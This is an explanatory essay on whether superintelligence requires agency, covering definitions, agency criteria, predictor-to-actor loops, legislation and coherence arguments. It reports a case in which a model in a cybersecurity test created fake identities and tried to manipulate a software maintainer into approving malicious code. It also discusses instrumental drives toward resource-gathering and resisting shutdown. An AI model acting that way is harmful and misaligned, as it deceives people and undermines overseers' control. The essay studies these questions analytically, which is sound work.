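# Does superintelligence require agency? Goals, capability and distributed intelligence

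## What do superintelligence, agency and distributed intelligence mean?

Superintelligence is cognitive performance far above that of humans across nearly all domains. The word usually refers to a future artificial intelligence, but it also covers enhanced human brains and very large, well-organised groups of people or machines. Writers disagree about whether a superintelligence would have to be an agent, meaning something that pursues goals. Some think it would, while others think it could be like a calculator, which returns answers but has no goals. Writers also disagree about whether it would have to be a single entity. Thousands of parties produce vaccines and supply chains with nobody directing the whole, and superhuman performance might conceivably arise the same way.

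The usual starting point is a definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Bostrom, quotes it: "any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans", and does so in nearly every field of interest. The test is performance, and "intellect" is a vague enough noun to cover many kinds of thing. A widely read online encyclopaedia opens its entry with a different noun and calls a superintelligence "a hypothetical agent". That may look like a trifle of wording, but anyone who starts from the second definition has already answered a question that the first leaves open. (Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formal measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by its success at goals, has the same feature.)

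Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, adds that the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind, which might cope by being tiny or virtual. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*). It can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, far outstrips that of any existing cognitive system (Leo and Pablo, *Collective superintelligence*). It does best on tasks that split into parts for parallel work, and it can be improved by adding members or organising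 them better.

The three forms of superintelligence differ in whether they imply agency. A human mind running a million times faster would presumably still want things, so that version of the speed form would be an agent. The description of the quality form does not include wanting anything. In the collective form, it is unclear where to look for agency, because the members might have goals while the whole has none, or the reverse.

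### Four things that people run together

Capability is what a system can do when given a task, regardless of what it would do unprompted. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence, which no biochemist could do as well by hand. It does nothing between queries, and it would predict the same shape whether the result led to a cure or a poison.

A system is goal-directed if it selects outputs because of the outcomes they bring about, and adjusts them when circumstances change. The standard example is a thermostat, which turns on the heating when someone opens a window and the room cools. The example is slightly awkward because a thermostat also runs unattended for years. A thermostat whose owner had to approve every switch would isolate goal-directedness better. The comparison between a warm room and a cold one was also made by the engineer who designed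 the thermostat, not by the device itself. Still, its output depends on the temperature it helps to produce, and it has almost no capability.

Autonomy is how long and how widely a system operates without a human approving its steps. A scheduled script that copies a folder at two every morning may run for a decade without anyone looking at it. If the disk is full, the copy fails, and the script runs the same way the next night. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) separates autonomy from agency because regulators can act on each separately. Whether a system seeks approval affects its autonomy, while its power to change an environment through tools affects its agency. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), which is about agents built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, instead counts independent operation as one of three dimensions of agency.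 The other two are preference rigidity, or keeping stable preferences from task to task, and goal persistence, or trying new routes to a goal when the old ones fail. This paper also sets out to define agency independently of intelligence, which is the distinction that matters for whether superintelligence requires agency.

Consciousness is having experiences, which a patient waking from an anaesthetic may do without planning or doing anything. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) notes that the question of whether agency requires consciousness involves assumptions that philosophers still dispute. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, distinguishes several views of agency. What Fourie calls the standard view requires mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that cause intentional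 action. The rival view treats agency as a spectrum from mere interactivity up through autonomy and adaptability. The strictest accounts come from enactivists, who ground agency in the way living things maintain themselves. Two enactivists, Barandiaran and Almendros, conclude that current large language models are not agents.

If the enactivists are right, any sufficiently capable computer that was not alive would be a superintelligence without agency. That would settle little, though, because a system that makes plans and finds ways around obstacles creates the same practical problems whether or not it is alive or feels anything. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) warns that "agentic", as the software industry uses it, is a technical term and does not carry the moral or epistemic sense of the philosophers' "agency". The disagreement about superintelligence is mostly about behaviour and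 what produces it, so the technical sense is usually enough.

### What makes a system an agent

Economists have a crisp answer: an agent maximises expected utility. *Math for AI safety* (2026) writes it as

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim Q_{\pi}}[u(\tau)]$$

Here π is a policy, a rule for choosing actions; τ is a course of events; Q is the agent's forecast of events under that policy; and u is the utility function, which scores each course of events. The agent follows the policy with the best expected score. The same work also presents a view from theoretical neuroscience, in which an agent is an active predictor. In this view, a goal is a probability distribution, and forming beliefs and choosing actions both minimise quantities built from surprise. If goals and beliefs can share one notation, we cannot tell from the notation alone which systems have goals.

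A worse problem with utility is that practically any behaviour maximises some utility function, as Richard Ngo argues in *AGI safety from first principles*, a 2020 series of essays on artificial general intelligence (AGI). For example, a rock maximises a utility function that ranks lying still highest.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a more practical test, the intentional stance. We take this stance towards a system when we attribute beliefs and desires to it and predict that it will do whatever serves those desires given those beliefs. People often do this with chess programs, expecting a program to defend its queen without having read its code. On this approach, asking whether the program really wants to win adds little once the prediction works. Ngo grants that calling something an agent is a modelling choice that suits some levels of description, but he objects that the stance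 works only if we already have a fair idea of the system's likely goals. We have that for people and chess programs, but not for a neural network with a trillion parameters.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assumed that an internal model of the world guides the agent, and derived mathematical bounds on what observers can infer from its past behaviour about its behaviour in new environments. These are limits in principle for anyone who has only behavioural data.

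Ngo's response is to look at the cognition inside. He lists six traits, each of them a matter of degree:

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. A model that learned only from abstract third-person data might know a great deal and leave itself out of the picture.
- Planning: it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones.
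- Consequentialism: it picks among plans by the value of their outcomes. (Moral philosophers use the word more narrowly.)
- Scale: effects far away or far in the future make a difference to its choice.
- Coherence: its parts pull together towards the plan it judges best. People with mixed feelings fall short here, and so do quarrelling committees.
- Flexibility: it revises the plan when circumstances change.

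Ngo claims only that this is the right sort of list, not that it is complete or exact. A calculator probably has none of the traits. A satellite navigator has a little consequentialism, because it reroutes drivers according to congestion. An oracle, a system that only answers questions, could be an agent that lacks planning or consequentialism. Ngo also distinguishes a system's own goals, if it has any, from the objective for which designers or evolution selected it. An insect serves its colony without understanding what a colony is, and a trading program could accumulate money without understanding what money does. The same distinction applies to the engineer's preference for a warm room and the thermostat's switching.

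*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as the ability to make choices, in three senses. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may have none, despite being highly intelligent. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it. The paper calls an entity agentic if it can make choices in all three senses, and treats each as a matter of degree.

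Their less obvious examples include a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. It has no goal if its training simply rewards accurate probabilities, but it has a preference if its makers artificially give one category double weight. This standard is easy to meet. A screening program would meet it if its makers counted a missed tumour as twice as bad as a false alarm. They hold that a language model that has learned only to model the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, but that the later training that turns it into a helpful assistant typically makes it so. They add that a goal is an arbitrary choice between one thing and its opposite, so it requires some persistent state to keep track of it.

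Bengio and colleagues treat intelligence as part of agency. When asking whether superintelligence requires agency, it is clearer to leave intelligence out of the definition, because otherwise every gain in intelligence would by definition be a gain in agency. Agency then consists of goal-directedness and the means to act on the world. Both come in degrees, and a system can have a lot of one and very little of the other.

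### One system on many machines, or many systems

"Distributed" also has two senses. One is physical distribution, as when a large AI model runs on thousands of chips in one or more buildings. Each chip multiplies its share of the numbers and passes on the results, and the output is the same, apart from rounding, as if one enormous chip had done all the work. Physical distribution matters to engineers and to anyone who wants to switch the model off, but no chip makes decisions, and we don't use the number of chips to judge how many minds are present.

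Decisions can also be distributed. In a market or a scientific community, many participants make their own choices, based on information and reasons that others may not share, and the overall result depends on how those choices interact. This requires little physical distribution, since one laptop could simulate a hundred traders with conflicting aims. A thousand processors, meanwhile, may run one agent or none, so the number of machines is a poor guide to the number of agents.

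### One drug candidate, four arrangements

Suppose a research group has one very capable model and wants a drug candidate, such as a small molecule that blocks a particular enzyme. Throughout this example, the model stays the same while its surroundings change.

In arrangement (a), a chemist types the request and the model returns a single answer. The model has the capability, but the goal most plausibly belongs to the chemist, who will decide whether to make the compound. The model may also have preferences of its own as a result of being trained as an assistant, according to Bengio and colleagues. A single answer gives an observer very little evidence of whether it does.

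In (b), the group puts the model in a loop with laboratory tools. The software around the model, often called a harness or scaffold, gives it memory, tools and repeated turns. The model proposes a molecule, a robot makes it, an assay measures how well it binds, and the harness feeds the measurement back to the model. This repeats until a molecule passes a threshold. The loop can do more than the model alone because it learns from experiments. It also chooses each output to bring about a particular outcome, and changes course when results are poor. By the definition above, the loop is an agent, even if the model on its own is not.

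Bengio and colleagues describe this conversion as a hazard for Scientist AI, their proposed system, which estimates probabilities and has no goals. A user could keep asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answers through external software, and feed the results back in. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) deliberately separate prediction from agency. Their Predictor forecasts what agents will do and what actions will cause, without choosing its forecasts for their effects, and any agency the system needs goes into explicit scaffolding code. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a scaffold that receives the goal, develops the plan and proposes actions, which go ahead only if they meet explicit safety criteria. The whole system can therefore be an agent even though the model is not. The formal safety argument covers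 only the Predictor, not agentic scaffolds built on top of it.

The final target in (b) still seems to be the chemist's, but this is less true of intermediate aims. *Math for AI safety* calls it an old reflex to assume that software cannot have goals and that the goal must therefore belong solely to the human operator. Fourie recounts a disclosure by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute about Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. During a cybersecurity test, the model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to manipulate a maintainer into approving malicious code. People had set the overall goal, but the model came up with the fake identities itself. Fourie treats the episode as anecdotal evidence, which is about right for a single case.

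In (c), a thousand copies of the model each pick a favourite from a shortlist, and the molecule with the most votes wins. The capability belongs to the group, which may well beat a single copy if the copies make different errors. If they all share one misconception about the enzyme, the vote will repeat it. Counting the votes adds no goal, because the counting takes no account of what the molecule would do to a patient, so any goal here must already have been present in the single copy. Since the voters are all the same model, this is closer to asking one adviser a thousand times than to asking a thousand advisers. Ngo makes the related point that identical agents in a collective should largely share goals, so we may be able to learn how goal-directed the group is by studying the original.

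In (d), the group buys what it needs in a market of specialised services, all running the same model with different tools and data. One designs molecules, another predicts toxicity, and others plan the synthesis or run the assays. Each sets its own prices and picks its own customers. The capability belongs to the market, since no single service could deliver the drug candidate. The buyer's goal is a molecule, and the goal of each service, or of its owner, is revenue. It is much less clear that the market itself has any goal. Ngo allows that a collective of specialists could be much more agentic than any of its members, and expects competition among members to undermine their coherence as a group. Whether the services form a group agent, with beliefs and goals of its own, would depend on how they are organised.

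The answers matter because many arguments about the danger of advanced AI assume an agent. In the best-known one, a capable system has a reason to stay in operation and gather resources because both help with almost any goal. Ngo points out that this leads to a dangerous pursuit of power only if the system's final goals are large enough to benefit and it follows the reasoning even to extreme outcomes. Bengio and colleagues hold that the dangers they describe require affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence together, and that removing any one would deal with most kinds of loss of control. If arrangement (a) contains no agent, these arguments do not apply to it, but other worries do. Someone may ask the model for a poison, or people may hand over decisions to a system that never sought them.

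## Do definitions of superintelligence already assume an agent?

Some definitions of superintelligence assume an agent. If intelligence means success at reaching goals, a superintelligence must have goals by definition. Defining intelligence as performance on tasks leaves open whether superintelligence requires agency. People who disagree about that question are therefore sometimes disagreeing only about what "intelligence" means.

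### The Legg-Hutter measure

The most exact goal-based definition comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected psychologists' definitions and summarized what these had in common in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

They considered leaving the goal out. They wrote that something could perhaps be intelligent in an abstract sense without any objective, but that nobody could observe its intelligence and it would have no practical consequence. That is right about a mind that stays silent. It seems wrong about a system that has no objective of its own but answers whatever people ask, since anyone can test its intelligence by asking something hard. Intelligence may be observable only when it is applied to a goal, but that goal could belong to the person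 asking rather than to the system.

In the formal version, a system and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the system's situation is. The system replies with an action. Legg and Hutter used rewards to convey goals because they did not want to assume that the system understands language. (Explaining a goal to a dog, they point out, is not very effective.) The intelligence of a system π is then

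$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- π is the system under test. Formally it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. It is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
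- V is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long random string generally has no description much shorter than itself.
- The factor 2 to the power −K(μ) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

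The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial can also fit those four numbers and give 58 next, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward this preference for simplicity on average.

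The score depends heavily on breadth. Deep Blue, IBM's top-level chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well scores higher, because the table helps a little in almost every environment.

AIXI is the theoretical agent with the highest possible score. It begins by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis, with simpler ones more probable. It updates the probabilities as observations come in, considers every possible future, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it, because K can't be computed in general, and the planning would be infeasible even if it could. The measure is also hard to turn into a practical test because, as Legg and Veness (2011) accept in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, it is computable only in the limit.

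Anyone who takes AIXI as the model of superintelligence starts with a planner that maximises reward, and so with an agent. But Legg and Hutter require much less of π in their formula. It can be an algorithm that prints the digits of a square root, or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard, and they place no limits on how it works inside. "Agent" here means little more than something that returns an output for each input. Agency enters the formula through V, which counts only the reward that a system collects through its actions.

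### An actor and a predictor

A toy example shows how much difference V makes. Suppose there are only three environments, with invented complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. The first two are based on games in *Universal Intelligence*. In the coin game, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. In the slide game, a player at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a tiny reward, or climb for no reward and then earn a larger one on the way down. In the third environment, a locked room, the player has to find a key and carry it to a door.

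The actor is built to collect reward and does well in all three. The predictor is superb at forecasting and does not respond to reward.

| Environment | Complexity (bits) | Weight | Actor's V | Predictor's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Slide | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Locked room | 5 | 1/32 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The actor's score is 0.225 + 0.1125 + 0.025 = 0.3625, out of a possible 0.406. The predictor's is 0.2475 + 0.0125 + 0.003, or about 0.263. The predictor may be able to forecast exactly what would happen if somebody climbed the slide, but it does not climb, because it outputs only forecasts and the environment processes them as moves.

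The size of the penalty depends on the weights, which favor the predictor here because its best game is the simplest. If the coin game and the locked room swapped complexities, the predictor would score about 0.068. With equal weights, the predictor would average 0.40 and the actor 0.87. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for Legg and Hutter's mathematical definition. Without the razor, it is hard to justify one set of weights over another. Still, the predictor would overtake the actor only if the coin game weighed nearly nine times as much as the other two games combined.

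But the two systems differ very little. If the predictor can forecast the rewards that would follow from any sequence of moves, a loop of the kind that Bengio and colleagues describe as a hazard could turn it into an actor by performing whichever option has the highest forecast reward. The predictor already has all the knowledge this requires, but the loop must look far enough ahead. At the slide, climbing earns nothing on the first turn, so a loop that compares only the next reward will always rest. A loop that compares two turns at a time will climb, because over the first two turns climbing and then sliding earns 0 + 1/4, while resting twice earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.047.

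Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe the same division of labour at the theoretical limit. They report recent work showing that AIXI's predictor could in principle handle most of the difficult computation. A general agent could then be built by adding explicit planning and decision-making to the predictor. They leave open how closely today's harnesses match that ideal.

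So the Legg-Hutter score depends on both knowing what would work and doing it, and a system that is able but unwilling to earn reward gets a low score. Legg and Hutter remark that an agent acting at random would have the lowest intelligence, at least among agents that are not "actively trying to perform badly". A system that avoided reward as reliably as possible in every environment would have to understand those environments about as well as AIXI does, but it would get the lowest score, which would give no indication of what it could do.

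### Definitions by task and skill

Other definitions start from what a system can do when somebody sets it a task. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. His measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far the tasks differed from anything it had met before. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach master strength at a new game, one after fifty practice matches and the other after fifty million, they are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by this measure.

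In Chollet's formal scheme, the intelligent system produces a "skill program", which then performs the task. So a system could write excellent software for running a power grid, hand it over and stop, and it would count as intelligent without ever controlling a grid. Success still requires a standard, but the task supplies it, and the system need not pursue that standard outside the task.

Under Chollet's definition, a system could outperform humans at everything people do today and still hardly be intelligent. A vast library of finished skill programs, for example, might perform that well but have almost no ability to learn anything new. Bostrom's test of performance would count the library as a superintelligence. Neither classification depends on whether the library has goals.

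In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler models advanced AI as a collection of services and applies the phrase "superintelligent-level" to the performance of tasks. The noun "a superintelligence" suggests an individual, but the adjective can describe a translation service that is simply very good at translating.

Genewein and colleagues give the most demanding definition. They use AGI for a system at about the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI, artificial superintelligence, for one that exceeds large groups of human experts in virtually every domain, which excludes narrow systems such as AlphaFold. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than this group, perhaps ten times as fast. They limit the experts' time and technology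 because, without those limits, the experts could first build an ASI and then have it solve the problem.

They also considered a higher bar, at which adding human helpers to the system would make no difference. They decided against it, partly because it could suggest that people would have no role, when they would still have to use the ASI to get results that people find worthwhile. That description fits a tool more naturally than an independent agent.

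Legg and Hutter co-wrote the report, which draws on their score for its notion of general intelligence, though not literally. Although that score is agent-based, the report allows a single ASI to be a collective of millions of instances. The formula permits this because π is any rule that turns a history into an action. A company that receives and answers all its post through one letterbox would fit. A market fits less well, because thousands of firms act at once on different information, and it is unclear which of their outputs would be the market's action.

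The experts' bar doesn't require an ASI to choose its own problems. But it covers "virtually all tasks", and a system that couldn't pursue an outcome through setbacks would fail many of them. For example, a group that spent ten years developing a vaccine would abandon failed candidates, run trials, and negotiate with suppliers and regulators. An oracle might pass if people carried out its instructions, but then the people would be supplying part of the performance.

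A task-based definition with a broad enough list of tasks therefore seems to require some agency. The system must be able to act as an agent during an assignment. It need not have any aims after the assignment ends, or any that it would pursue against instructions. Those much stronger properties are the ones that worry people.

### Definitions in law and politics

Public texts mostly define superintelligence by performance, even when their sponsors fear something else. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development can proceed safely and controllably. The preamble describes superintelligence as able to significantly outperform all humans on essentially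 all cognitive tasks, without mentioning goals or autonomy. But it contrasts superintelligence with "AI tools", which suggests that the drafters had something more independent in mind.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, includes autonomy in its definition of artificial superintelligence. To qualify, a system must be able to operate autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, match or exceed human performance across most domains, and have the potential to modify itself in ways that could evade human control. The definition also covers systems that someone could easily modify to have all these features.

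Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban artificial superintelligence, and their definitions leave out autonomy. Under their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system qualifies if it meets either of two definitions. The first is that it has, or someone could easily modify it to have, capabilities that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The second is that it could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity.

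The summary had changed by the time they introduced the bill later in September 2026. The sponsors' release, which appears as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines a superintelligence as an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", or has sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity. This version drops "match". Under the earlier wording, a system that merely equalled people at a broad range of tasks would have been illegal, and that is close to what Genewein and colleagues call AGI. Both versions are summaries, and a court would go by the text of the bill.

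Either version of the ban would cover a superhuman oracle, even if it had no goals. Yet Sanders focused on independence, asking whether people want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Casar spoke of superintelligence controlled by "the wrong humans or by rogue AI". Casar's concern fits the definition better, because a system with no goals of its own can still be dangerous when someone else supplies them.

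The wording about easy modification in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the early Sanders-Casar summary may matter more than whether a definition mentions "autonomy". If a short loop can turn a predictor into an actor, then people could easily modify a very capable predictor to act autonomously, and a law with that wording would treat such a predictor almost like an actor. Without that wording, the law would need to specify whether the regulated system is the model alone or the model together with its harness.

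The newest federal usage of "super intelligence" does not require a system to have goals of its own. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order applies to official documents of the executive branch, and for now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). That meaning comes from a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives, so a spam filter qualifies.

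The order also gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new definition, which only Congress could enact. On the day of the order, Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its commitments concern conduct and apply regardless of how intelligent a model is. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and prevent the models from hacking or gaining access to systems in unintended ways. Autonomy is among the accord's concerns, but it is not part of what "super intelligence" currently means in federal documents.

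### Capability and power

The disempowerment clause in the Sanders-Casar bill raises a different problem. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, object that people confuse capability with power. Capability is a property of the system, while power depends on where people put the system, what they connect it to and who can stop it. They argue that people define AGI by properties of the system but care about it because of its supposed effects, and that the two are only loosely linked.

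They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where it was obvious whether the bomb had gone off. They think no level of capability is so significant that reaching it would put AI beyond human control. The same reasoning applies to thresholds for superintelligence.

Whether a model meets a definition like this depends on people's defences as well as on the model. Suppose a model could shut down every power grid in a country in March, but in April the grid operators repair the flaws it would have used. The model might have had "sufficient capabilities" to disempower people in March and lacked them in April, even though it had not changed.

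Capability can also help a system gain power, so somemight reply that the objection goes too far. A system that finds unknown flaws in software can gain access that nobody gave it, and a persuasive one might talk an official into granting more. This reply has some force, but it assumes that the system, or a person using it, tries to turn its skill into access. The objection is therefore strong against a threshold based on capability alone and weaker against a warning about a capable system that seeks access for itself, although defences matter even then.

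### General and instrumental intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the meaning of "intelligence" changes partway through the usual argument for existential risk from AI. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), they reconstruct the argument from two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

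Müller and Cannon hold that losing control to a superintelligence requires general intelligence, the broad kind humans have, which includes the ability to think about whether goals are worth pursuing. In their view, orthogonality makes sense for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to given ends. An argument that uses both claims as premises is invalid if each premise relies on a different notion of intelligence. If both rely on the same notion, they argue, at least one premise is false. They accept that instrumental AI could do very serious damage through bad design or misuse, but they would not attribute that damage to superintelligence.

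The mathematician Olle Häggström defended the standard argument in a 2021 paper. A machine may well be able to reflect on its goals, but that doesn't mean it will give them up. When it considers changing a goal, it has to judge the change by the standard it has, which is its present goal. A machine built to make paperclips could follow every argument in moral philosophy and conclude that adopting any of them would mean fewer paperclips.

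AIXI is as general as any system could be, yet it is purely instrumental, because it never evaluates whether reward is worth having. If the Legg-Hutter measure captures general intelligence, then general and instrumental intelligence are not distinct in the way Müller and Cannon's argument requires. They could reply that AIXI is a poor example of reflection because its original form cannot represent itself as part of its environment. Genewein and colleagues explain that this is because no computable environment contains AIXI. But they also cite a recent extension of the theory to agents that are part of the world they reason about, so this reply may not hold for long.

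The dispute depends largely on whether a system could deal with people in every domain without ever being open to changing its own aims. Lawyers regularly argue well for positions they do not hold, which suggests that someone can understand reasons without being moved by them. This is some evidence for Häggström's side, though lawyers do sometimes revise their other aims.

Even if he is right, using the instrumental sense throughout leaves a different gap in the argument. Orthogonality concerns how intelligence combines with final goals, but a system might be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition and have no final goals. The familiar warnings are about a machine that pursues goals, so anyone who applies them to every superintelligent system must show either that superhuman performance brings goals with it or that developers will add them.

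## Do theoretical arguments show that high capability brings goals?

No theoretical argument so far proves that a highly capable system must have goals. The best-known arguments describe how a system would behave if it already had goals. An argument about training comes closer, because it gives a reason to expect goals in systems that developers train on hard problems.

### Money pumps

The oldest argument starts from consistent preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. Starting with A, it pays $1 to swap A for C, $1 to swap C for B, and $1 to swap B for A. It then has A again but is $3 poorer, and nothing stops it from repeating the swaps.

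*Expected utility formalism* illustrates what decision theorists call a money pump with someone who swaps pizza toppings until they have the same mushroom slice as before and one penny less. Their strategy is "dominated", meaning that another strategy, in this case keeping the original slice, would have done strictly better. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, adds that the agent must know in advance which choices it will face. Otherwise it might lose money through ignorance, even if its preferences were sensible.

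In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what consistent choice requires when outcomes are uncertain. Their theorem is about lotteries, which are options that give each possible outcome some probability. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists the four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X. If both are true, it is indifferent.
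- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when we mix both with the same third lottery. A 30% chance of X and otherwise Z beats a 30% chance of Y and otherwise Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

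An agent meets all four conditions if and only if we can give each outcome a number u, its utility, such that

$$X \succeq Y \iff \mathbb{E}[u(X)] \geq \mathbb{E}[u(Y)]$$

The curved sign means "is at least as preferred as", and E is the average over a lottery's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. We find the numbers by offering the agent gambles. Say it prefers an apple to a pear and a pear to a plum. We set the apple's utility at 1 and the plum's at 0. If the agent is indifferent between getting a pear for sure and a gamble with a 60% chance of the apple and a 40% chance of the plum, the pear's utility is 0.6.

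Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, sees the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. With 100 outcomes there are 4,950 pairs to compare and infinitely many lotteries, but 100 utilities are enough to work out every choice among them.

Others drew a much bigger conclusion. Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving systems would be driven to represent their goals as utility functions, and that almost all of them would protect those functions from modification. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, argued that if an agent is not visibly defeating its own ends, we can view it as maximising expected utility. A superintelligence would presumably notice and avoid any blunder that we could spot, so it would look to us like a utility maximiser. It seems easy to infer from this that it would pursue goals, gather resources and resist shutdown.

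Omohundro claimed that these drives would appear in advanced AI "of any design", but his derivation starts with "goal-seeking systems", so it assumes that the AI has goals. *AI prediction case study 5 Omohundro's AI drives* argues that even if the theorem shows that an agent with inconsistent preferences would lose assets in certain circumstances, it does not directly follow that the agent will be driven to become a utility maximiser. The agent loses nothing if nobody offers it the ruinous series of trades.

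### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Shah's reply to the coherence argument relies on the same fact as Ngo's example of the rock: its conclusion is true of everything, and so tells us nothing about goals. Shah shows how to construct the utility function for any system at all. Let h be the entire history of the world up to some moment, and define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the system would take action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

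The system scores 1 at every step, the highest possible, so even a robot that twitches at random maximises this function.

A system that loses money to a money pump may still be consistent, because it might value the whole sequence of swaps. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to travel to Paris and then pays to come back. They end up back home with less money, but they wanted to spend some time in Paris. We can't tell whether they wasted the money without knowing what they care about.

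This move fails if utility depends only on the state of the world at a given time, and not on how it came about, because circular swaps are then a loss. But Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's preferences would take that form. The assumption is close to what the argument was supposed to prove, that the system cares about outcomes.

He also considers a universe without uncertainty, where the AI could predict everything. A dangerous AI would presumably still be dangerous there, but the theorem would not need lotteries and would require little more than transitivity, meaning that a machine that picks X over Y and Y over Z also picks X over Z. It would be strange if a threat to humanity followed from that.

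*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) concludes that Shah is broadly correct but treats the issue as more complex than he does. Its author later lost confidence in its definitions but stood by the general point.

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but argues that it misses a connection. In his view, a system's behaviour will look goal-directed when it is useful to model the system as a utility maximiser. The twitching robot's utility function is just a list of all its twitches, so it doesn't help us predict them, because we would have to know them before we could write it down. For a chess program, "it prefers winning" is a very short description that helps predict thousands of moves.

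This seems right, and it explains why the trivial utility functions feel like a trick. But the original inference still fails, because knowing that a system is very capable isn't enough to tell us whether a utility function usefully describes it. To find that out, we have to look at the system or at how people made it.

Another defence of the coherence argument appeals to training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, and training strengthens those that earn reward. If the reward depends on later results, a strategy that wastes energy going in circles scores badly, so training should remove it and is unlikely to produce a system that values circular trades for their own sake.

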